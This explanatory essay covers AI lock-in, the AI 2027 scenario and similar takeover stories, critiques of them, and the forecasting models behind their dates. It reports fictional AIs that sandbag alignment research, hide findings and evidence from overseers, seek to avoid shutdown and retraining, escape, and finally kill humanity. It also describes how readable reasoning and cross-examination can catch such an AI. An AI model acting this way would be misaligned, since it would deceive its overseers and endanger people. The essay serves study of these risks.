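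The founders of a state can write a constitution, but later generations who disagree about its meaning can't ask them what they meant. With advanced AI, founders could leave behind a detailed digital record of their values, including AI systems or copies of their own minds that could rule on new cases. The objection is that even a perfect record of their values may not settle later questions. A founder might never have considered whether a digital mind can own property, and a stored copy of that founder might give different answers depending on how someone explained the issue. The institution would then have to decide which answer to accept.

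The record also has to survive, and the engineering for this is well understood. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each piece of data, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at the next check. If the computer always goes with the majority, it errs only when at least two copies are wrong, and the probability of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the probability falls to about one in a hundred quadrillion. These figures assume that the copies fail independently. Someone who secretly altered the checking program could corrupt all of them at once, so keeping the data safe for millions of years requires security as well as reliable storage.

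Human institutions also change because their members die and the new ones want different things. An institution staffed by AI could avoid this by restoring its staff from the stored originals when their goals began to drift, and by having many copies check one another's decisions. But even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over long periods. Tegmark calculates that an accident with a yearly probability of one in a thousand is 99.995 percent certain to happen within 10,000 years. By the same arithmetic, an institution would need a yearly risk of failure of about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Current alignment methods are far less reliable than that, though the risk might fall over time as the institution corrected its weaknesses.

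Finally, the institution must have no rival strong enough to defeat it. Finnveden and his co-authors imagined that most of the world's economic and military powers would set it up together and give it the means to defend itself. Technology alone cannot meet this political condition. Countries with deep disagreements would have to agree on which values to preserve for ever, unless one of them imposed its own, for instance after an AI-enabled coup. Settlements around distant stars might later diverge, because even a radio message would take years to reach them. An alien civilisation could also interfere, if one exists.

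Lock-in may not require superintelligence. In the outcome called 1984, people keep watch on one another with technology far simpler than AGI, nobody is powerful enough to change the rules, and the state lasts for many millennia. Past totalitarian states usually collapsed, but none could record every phone call and purchase. A former officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police, recalled that his department could tap only 40 phones at a time.

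### Physics, motives and institutions

Some claims about the distant future rest on much better evidence than others. In about a billion years the Sun will be hot enough to boil away the oceans, and no message can travel faster than light. Physicists have thoroughly tested the theories behind such claims, and the claims hold whichever of Tegmark's twelve outcomes for the next 10,000 years comes about. Tegmark therefore finds the ultimate limits of life easier in some ways to study than the next few decades. New discoveries in physics might show that life can do even more than present theories allow.

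Physical limits determine only what future life could do. Tegmark admits that such life might settle for endless entertainment and never leave the solar system, but he suspects that ambition is common among advanced life because more energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. Selection is another reason to expect expansion, because if most civilisations stayed at home and a few spread out, the few would eventually occupy most of the space. We can't infer from either argument what the expanding minds would care about or whether they would be conscious.

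The evidence about institutions is weaker still. According to Tegmark, the Catholic Church is the only organisation to have survived for two millennia, which is 0.2% of a million years, and it has changed considerably in that time. We therefore cannot infer from history whether an institution run by AI would last for a million years. Finnveden and his co-authors rely instead on an engineering argument that removes the known causes of change one at a time, so it does not cover causes that nobody has thought of.

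If lock-in is possible, it would reverse the usual rule that longer-range forecasts are less reliable. Nobody could say beforehand which values would win, but once lock-in had happened, anyone who knew the institution's goals could predict the broad course of the next million years better than people today can predict the next ten. The people who set up the first powerful AI institutions may therefore influence the distant future more than anyone after them. That strengthens the case for an expiry date like the one Forethought suggested for a joint AGI project.

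## Dated stories: AI 2027 and similar narratives

The arguments about takeovers and coups mostly don't specify when each step would happen or who could stop it. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives both month by month. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to one of two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, people survive and prosper, but a small committee controls the AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people have read it, including the US vice president, JD Vance.

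### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content of AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They started with the period up to mid-2025, wrote what seemed most likely to happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

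Writing a scenario forwards makes it harder for authors to fit each event to an ending they have already chosen, but it does not remove their other biases. People who expect a takeover will probably find each step towards one more plausible than other people would.

This process produced the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors added the slowdown ending later because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. They say it was harder to write because they had to get from a bad situation to a good result. They thought the race ending was the most plausible continuation, and the slowdown ending was their best guess at how humans could stay in control from the same starting point.

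Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI by 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining half over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance reaches 50 percent only at the end of 2029. When the story came out, Lifland's median for the first milestone, a superhuman coder, was 2030. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

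AI 2027 expresses more confidence in the early part of its story, which mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores to the end of 2026. After that, AI speeds up its own development and the old trends are a poor guide. In the story, AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating every human at everything. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, or in about ten weeks to five years.

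On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

### From coding agents to an AI that hides its goals

OpenBrain focuses on AI that can help with AI research, to stay ahead of its American competitors and China. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 lets it improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without AI. China has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, so its government starts to merge the country's AI companies around one firm, DeepCent.

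In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself onto them and avoid detection. OpenBrain keeps the model secret, but Chinese spies steal it in February. AI 2027 describes the theft in unusual detail: an insider's login gives the thieves access to about 25 servers, they take roughly 4 percent of the model from each, and the active part of the operation lasts less than two hours.

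Even with the stolen model, China's DeepCent is still moving at half OpenBrain's speed in August, because it has much less computing power. But the theft makes American officials think of AI as an arms race and put military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

OpenBrain then makes two technical advances in March. Today's models reason through hard problems by writing out words and reading them back. Each word or part of a word carries about 17 bits of information, while the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. OpenBrain feeds those numbers directly back into the model. This passes on perhaps 1,000 times as much information, but humans can't read the resulting reasoning. OpenBrain also improves a kind of self-teaching in which a model uses a lot of computing power to find good answers and a new model learns to produce them quickly.

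The result is Agent-3, the first superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which match the output of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. But algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because experiments still need scarce computing power and Agent-3 is not yet good at choosing which ones to run.

In AI 2027, researchers can train Agent-3 to answer truthfully where they can check its answers, but elsewhere the training rewards whatever looks good to them. Early in training, Agent-3 sometimes invents data. It does this less often as training continues, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

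Agent-4 arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and now makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Because training rewarded success far more than honesty, Agent-4's goals are to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It plans to make the next model loyal to itself.

The humans find some evidence of this. Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when they add random noise to its internal workings, as if it had been holding back. Tools that read its internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks, but these tools often give false alarms. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. Those opposed answer that the evidence is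 inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

The gaps between the four milestones shrink because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. The AI Futures Project gives the progress multiplier at each milestone.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 times |
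| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

AI 2027 says that if AI still reasons in mostly honest English when it automates AI research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be considerably more hopeful. The story could also be too optimistic. AI 2027 describes it as very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4, in which case the committee would have nothing to vote on.

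### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes a few quick changes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

By November, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 are at work. They win the committee's trust through ordinary office politics, producing reassuring evidence and keeping alarming evidence from its members. AI 2027 deliberately does not give Agent-5 the power to talk anyone into anything. It suggests the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, since most of the people it deals with already want to believe it.

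China is now three months behind, and its leader has seen disturbing evidence of misalignment. He offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because he thinks the US is winning. Over the holidays, people are optimistic, the economy is booming, and politics is friendlier. According to the AI Futures Project, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans could have kept control.

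In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and Chinese AI persuades Beijing of the same about the US. Both countries set up special zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries' AI systems propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 is supposed to serve both Americans and Chinese but actually serves the two AIs that designed it.

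Life is very good for a while, with cures for most diseases and a generous income for people who have lost their jobs. Then Consensus-1 starts to need the land that people live on. In mid-2030 it spreads biological weapons that infect almost everyone without causing symptoms, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

This story follows Bostrom's takeover scenario, with a covert phase that lasts more than two years and looks much like gradual disempowerment. In 2028, officials still have the formal right to overrule the AI, but they almost always accept its advice, so they have little real power left by the time it attacks.

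### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The two futures diverge because two members vote differently on the same evidence.

OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise as before. They put the same questions to copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks. The copies cannot agree on a story, so they contradict one another. The humans learn that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read an AI's internal workings and had hidden this from them, and they shut it down.

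Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can read its plans. It speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The researchers try different training methods and read Safer-1's reasoning to see which goals each method produces. By January 2028 they have an aligned model, Safer-2, which helps them check a more powerful successor. Safer-4, which is superintelligent, follows in April. By then AI has written most of the safety tests, and the researchers know they might have missed something.

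These precautions shrink OpenBrain's lead over China. To protect it, the president effectively shuts down five rival American projects in November 2027 and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. Even so, the two countries' AI is about equally capable by December. The extra computing power then lets OpenBrain slowly pull ahead. The "slowdown" lasts only a few months before the two countries are racing again.

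China does not take the same precautions, and its AI stays misaligned. In July 2028 it secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 negotiates a deal and tells the White House the truth. Two years later, protests in China lead to a bloodless coup and democratic elections, with AI covertly guiding events. Countries then join a world government called the United Nations but clearly under American control.

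### Why the hopeful ending leaves a committee in charge

After the merger, the committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the AI's basic instructions. They can also read one another's conversations with it, which makes it hard for any member to plot against the others. These rules do nothing to protect people outside the committee from its members acting together.

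The measures that saved humanity also gave the committee its power. Merging the companies gave OpenBrain the computing power to pull ahead of China, but it also removed every American rival. Alignment gave the committee an AI that obeys it. With robots in the army and AI in the civil service, the committee no longer depends on people who could refuse its orders.

The Oversight Committee lets the 2028 election go ahead more or less fairly and offers both main parties the same help from AI. Some members do this on principle, and others worry that a colleague would go public if they didn't. The AI Futures Project leaves open what happens next. If the members fell out, one side might turn to Congress for support, and control could spread from there to the public. But the members could also keep their power, probably permanently. The project suspects that they would have settled this among themselves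 by 2028, long before outsiders noticed.

To save humanity after the vote to slow down, the experts in *AI 2027* still had to catch Agent-4 lying, find a training method that worked within about three months, and pull ahead of China again without starting a war. *AI 2027* calls its assumptions about alignment optimistic and does not recommend copying this ending. The AI Futures Project sets out the path it would recommend in a later scenario, *AI 2040*.

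### Other stories

Kokotajlo had tried the method on his own four years earlier in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which he wrote for a workshop on stories of this kind. He described 2022, then described 2023 as if everything in his account of 2022 had happened, and continued in this way to 2026. He had meant to go on until the story reached a utopia, human extinction or some other ending. The published part contains no takeover. It gives rough figures for the size and cost of AI models, and its AI systems mostly make obvious mistakes that people can correct.

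The main danger in the 2021 story is propaganda. By 2026 the internet has split into separate territories, each with its own AI-driven censorship, and politics in the West is close to paralysed. Reviewers attacked this part of the story. Katja Grace pointed out soon after publication that many older Americans still got their news from television, radio and print. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Collier (2026) objected that AI had changed public debate much less than Kokotajlo had expected. Kokotajlo replied that he had probably been wrong, though he thought the effect was hard to measure.

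He also told Collier why he still writes stories, even though a complete story is much less likely to come true than a single prediction. Writing one can reveal that a future makes more sense than he thought, or that it has plot holes he can't fix. Sometimes it also raises a question that nobody has asked. In 2021, for example, he had to decide what chatbots would come to believe about themselves, which he hadn't considered until he reached that part of the story.

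*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes one of the worst futures that the safety researcher Joshua Clymer considered plausible. He did not expect AI to advance as fast as it does in the story. It begins in early 2025, when a company uses a loop of self-improvement to train a powerful model called U3. The staff cannot follow U3's reasoning, but competition leads them to ignore their worries. U3 becomes superintelligent and secretly takes control of the company's computers. The AI Futures Project lists the story among those good enough to have earned its $2,500 prize.

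A fair question about the story is whether the company would really do so little once it could no longer understand its most powerful system. *AI 2027* covers this more fully, with a leaked memo, an angry Congress and a close vote. The objection that two years is too short is weaker, because the story's author did not offer it as a forecast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a third story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematics problems overnight on a huge number of chips. Sable realises that further training would change what it wants, so it plans to escape. It copies itself to computers outside the company, gets money and human helpers, and later releases an engineered virus that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect events to follow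 this plot. They compared the problem to playing chess against a far stronger player, where you can be sure that you will lose without knowing which moves will beat you.

Critics of the book objected most to how suddenly Sable becomes dangerous. If AI improved gradually, weaker systems would probably try something similar and fail, and people could learn from those failures. In *AI 2027* the improvement takes longer and there are several warnings, but people have only weeks to act on the most serious ones.

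The stories also differ over whether the AI needs to escape. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors thought Agent-4 would probably not escape, because someone might notice, whereas an AI that seems trustworthy gets more responsibility every month and the chance to design its successor. If they are right, preventing escapes would do little to stop a takeover like the one in *AI 2027*.

### Would society adopt AI so quickly?

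The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known answer to stories like these in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that a new technology changes the world only as fast as people and organisations can learn to use it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Hospitals and armies need far more reliability than an impressive demonstration can show.

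This is a serious objection to the later part of *AI 2027*, where robots fill whole regions with factories within about two years. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent AI could convert existing factories about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War, but describes this estimate as very uncertain. The objection is weaker against the events of 2027, most of which take place inside a single company that is eager to use its own AI. Real AI companies already use their own models heavily for coding.

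Kokotajlo told Collier that, if anything, he had underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. In 2021 he had expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and the real number is higher. Collier replied that she had meant physical things, and that he had expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, when it actually got worse. Kokotajlo accepted this but pointed out that he had been right to be pessimistic about self-driving cars. The popularity of chatbots is poor evidence about robot factories, because people can start using a chatbot without building anything.

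The two camps later wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* together (Kapoor et al., 2025). They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that it might still be failing at routine tasks in 2029. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so AI should not control critical systems on its own. In the race ending of AI 2027, the American government goes against this advice by giving Agent-5 a central role in the military.

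In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They called AI transformative, expected it to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the idea that it could automate AI research. But they did not assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they still expected people and institutions to set the pace of change. They also saw a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and more open-ended work.

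The main disagreement is now about how long AI will take, after it automates coding, to learn to judge which research is worth doing. This skill is hard to train because research results take so long to come in. In *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding in March 2027 and matches the best humans at this judgement by August. If learning that judgement took ten years instead of five months, people would have far longer to respond to any warning signs.

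### Could people defend themselves?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the story gives the attacker superhuman technology but leaves everyone else almost defenceless. A civilisation that can cure most diseases and cover the land with factories should also be able to detect new germs early and filter the air in its buildings. Better software could protect computers, and people could have their own AI to warn them about manipulation. He therefore thinks an AI that tried to kill everyone might well fail.

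A reply on LessWrong, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, points out that AI would have to invent and build these defences, and that by 2029 all the best AI in the story is on the same side. That AI could design air filters that don't work, or not make them at all. The reply also argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any a human author can think of.

Both arguments depend on who controls the second-best AI. If every advanced system belongs to one alliance, Buterin's defences arrive too late or contain hidden flaws. By 2030 Consensus-1 also runs the armies and factories, so stopping its virus would save people only if they could stop its drones as well. His argument is much stronger if several groups have powerful AI they can trust and install the defences before handing over their armies.

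### Would the AI be hostile, and would the race be so close?

In AI 2027, Agent-4 cares about humans roughly as much as most humans care about insects. The authors chose this because a story has to be specific, but they said it was also quite plausible that such an AI would care about people to some extent. Consensus-1 has the whole solar system to expand into, so it would give up very little by leaving the Earth to humans. Even slight concern for them might therefore be enough for humanity to survive, though it would not give them back control.

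Critics of the slowdown ending think it makes alignment too easy. Safer-2 is aligned only about three months after the vote, and the researchers check its alignment by reading its reasoning. If the model had learned to keep its real intentions out of what it wrote, they could have approved another misaligned model like Agent-4.

The plot also depends on a close race with China. China is only two months behind, which frightens the committee but lets the president believe he can still win. With a gap of two years, OpenBrain could have paused at little risk. The story also assumes that neither government will accept a treaty while it thinks it is ahead, although China makes a generous offer and most Americans support talks. Such a story could encourage a race by making one look inevitable. AI 2027 says that it was not written to bring about the future it describes, and that its authors hope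 this future never happens.

These stories assume a single American leader, which already looks doubtful. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a new version in which two American competitors are only one month behind OpenBrain, and it reconsiders whether OpenBrain would manage to shut down Agent-4. With rivals that close, a vote to slow down would put another American company in front, unless the government could make them all slow down together.

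## Numerical models behind the dates

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives nine months after the first superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project supported this pace with numerical models, which it has since rebuilt several times. Its forecasts shifted later by years during 2025, gradually moved earlier in 2026, and then moved sharply earlier that November, after an outside group estimated how much AI was speeding up research at one leading company.

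### How AI research can speed itself up

All of these models describe the same feedback loop, in which AI does part of the work of AI research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI does more of the work. Two constraints limit this loop. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. They also need computing power to test their ideas, so extra researchers, human or AI, add little if they have to wait for chips.

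Economists who study research use an equation of this kind:

g = k × R^λ ÷ S^β

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency: how much AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power |
| g | The growth rate of S |
| R | Research labour, both human and AI |
| λ (lambda) | How much extra labour helps. At 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace. At 0.5, it adds only 41 percent, because the new researchers wait for chips or repeat one another's work. |
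| β (beta) | How quickly improvements get harder to find as S rises |
| k | A constant that sets the starting pace |

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in step with S. Putting S in place of R gives:

g = k × S^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, a tenfold rise in efficiency makes growth about 1.6 times as fast. If the two values are swapped, growth falls to about 0.6 of its earlier rate. Modellers often write λ/β as r, so the condition for a software-only intelligence explosion is that r exceeds 1. A company that keeps buying chips can go on improving quickly even if r is below 1. The equation sets no upper limit on software efficiency, though there must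 be one.

The current models of this loop go back to the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Three years earlier, Ajeya Cotra had estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain and predicted when developers would have it. Her median was 2050. Davidson used her method to set the computing power required and added the loop. He divided research on AI software and chips into many tasks, then estimated how much AI would have to improve to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. Each task that AI takes over speeds up the research, so AI can automate the remaining tasks sooner.

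Davidson's model, with his own settings, predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the same model with newer data gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Why 1.5 million coders give only a fourfold gain

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's first superhuman coder matches 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed, but the progress multiplier is only four.

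Suppose a research team spends three-quarters of its time writing code and the rest choosing experiments and waiting for results. Even if coding took no time, each project would still need the remaining quarter, so the team could work at most four times as fast, however many coders it added. The multiplier in the story reaches 25 only when AI also matches the best researchers at choosing experiments, and so learns more from the same chips.

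A progress multiplier also overstates how much faster AI itself improves, because it covers only algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. If algorithms improve ten times as fast while computing power grows at its usual rate, AI progress overall is about 5.5 times as fast (half of ten plus half of one).

### The first timelines model and its critics

The AI Futures Project started its forecast of when a superhuman coder would arrive from a measurement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives each AI model a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds at 80 percent of tasks that take a person two hours.

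The April 2025 model extended this trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. It could use either an exponential curve, on which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, or a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrived in September 2028 on the exponential curve and in January 2027 on the superexponential one, a difference of 20 months.

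*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, objects to the superexponential curve in particular. Such a curve needs a strong justification because its shape largely determines the forecast date, while current AI ability hardly affects it. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years, so the horizon becomes infinite by that point whether AI can manage tasks of an hour or of a second today.

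The AI Futures Project justifies the curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, at which point the horizon has to become infinite. This supports expecting the trend to bend upwards at some time, but it doesn't show that the bend will come in the next few years or how sharp it will be. titotal also criticised the model for treating some of its most influential settings as if they were known exactly, which made its range of dates too narrow.

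A blogger who had run the simulation also found superexponential growth suspicious, and recalls in *The practical value of flawed models* setting its chance to about zero. Zvi Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to the model, arguing in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that titotal in several places demanded too close a match between the model's curves and past data.

Lifland released a corrected version on 8 June 2025, while titotal was still working on the critique. titotal thought it answered some of his objections but left most of them unresolved. The AI Futures Project later described further mistakes in the old model. The model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This is equivalent to setting β to zero in the equation above, so that improvements never get harder to find. The program also left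 out the computing power that experiments need, and a bug made it exaggerate how much AI would help before reaching the superhuman coder milestone.

titotal did this work in his spare time, on a program of about 300 lines. Sarma and colleagues think models this influential deserve the kind of hostile testing that climate models and economic forecasts get, from institutions independent of the companies whose future they predict.

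### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced its separate models of timelines and takeoff with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. The first ends when AI can do all of a company's coding. The modeling of this stage still relies on METR's trend, but it also accounts for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI's help with research. In the second stage AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The third runs from fully automated research to superintelligence, or until progress fades.

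The new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model did with a superexponential curve. The project traced the difference to four changes.

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, partly because improvements get harder to find | 2 years |
| New estimates of other settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
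| The leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need scarce computing power | 1 year |

Only about seven months of this shift to later dates came from AI time horizons growing more slowly than the project had expected. Most of the rest came from the project revising its view of how research works, so the shift did not mean that AI was stalling in 2025.

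Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long if better research taste is the only thing driving progress. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months at the old ratio and 13 years at the new one. The new model predicts a shorter wait than that because computing power and coding also improve, but an explosion is no longer its normal result. The doublings got faster in 38 percent of its runs.

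Each run uses different settings, drawn from ranges the forecasters chose. The AI Futures Project admits that evidence supports only some of these ranges and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters also adjust the results. Lifland's settings gave late 2030 as the median date for AI that can do all of a company's coding. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and kept a 10 percent chance that it would come after 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo's settings gave about 2029. He intuitively expected an earlier date but mostly deferred to the model.

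Kokotajlo was also nervous about relying so heavily on time horizons. He didn't know whether an AI could replace every programmer once it could handle one-month tasks, or only once it could handle 100-year tasks. He would rather have extrapolated how much AI speeds up coding, but there was no reliable series of measurements.

### From task length to coding speed

By August 2026 there was enough data to try two other ways of estimating when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work when they use AI. The other extrapolates AI companies' revenue.

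A simple version of the uplift method needs only three numbers and can be done by hand. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 when AI can replace all the coders, and five months for the gain to double. The gain is the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

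The starting number is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date by a year, to May 2029. Doubling the gain every 3.6 months instead of every five, as one reading of Anthropic's surveys suggests, would bring the date forward to November 2027. Both changes move the date much less than the choice of curve could in the old model.

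Extrapolating revenue is a cruder forecasting method. The project calculated in 2025 that if the leading AI companies' revenue kept growing about fourfold a year from $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion at the end of 2031, comparable to the output of the world economy. Every earlier technology industry stopped growing that fast long before it got so big. The forecasters still gave the method some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

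All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. But the methods set only the level of ability that AI has to reach. The model uses the same assumptions about computing power and research to work out when AI gets there, so an error in those assumptions would affect all three dates. The forecasters still disagreed. Assuming that companies go as fast as they can, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace all the coders was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

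### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Until then, outsiders estimating how much AI was speeding up research had mostly relied on surveys and on figures the companies chose to publish. In July 2026, for example, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models implied that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

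METR then spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

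The main public evidence of the acceleration is a single score that Anthropic calculates for each model from many tests. The score rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as it had before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

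Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included data on models the company had not yet released. Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

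METR may have overestimated the acceleration. The score covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had recently risen further. It found no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it did not trust this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

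Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. His argument is reasonable, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR found hard to interpret.

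METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But the review is less reassuring than Anthropic's public account, because METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the gain. Lifland and colleagues used 1.7 and calculated that this put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

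The 1.7-fold figure describes overall progress, so it implies a larger gain in staff productivity. Because growth in computing power had not sped up, algorithms must have improved more than 1.7 times as fast as before. The productivity of research labour must have risen by even more, because the need to run experiments limits how much it can speed up progress.

Less than three months earlier, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much in November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which produced its most aggressive results. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of this low estimate in the model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion.

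They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers alone. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Lifland's medians show how far the project's forecasts have moved, both earlier and later.

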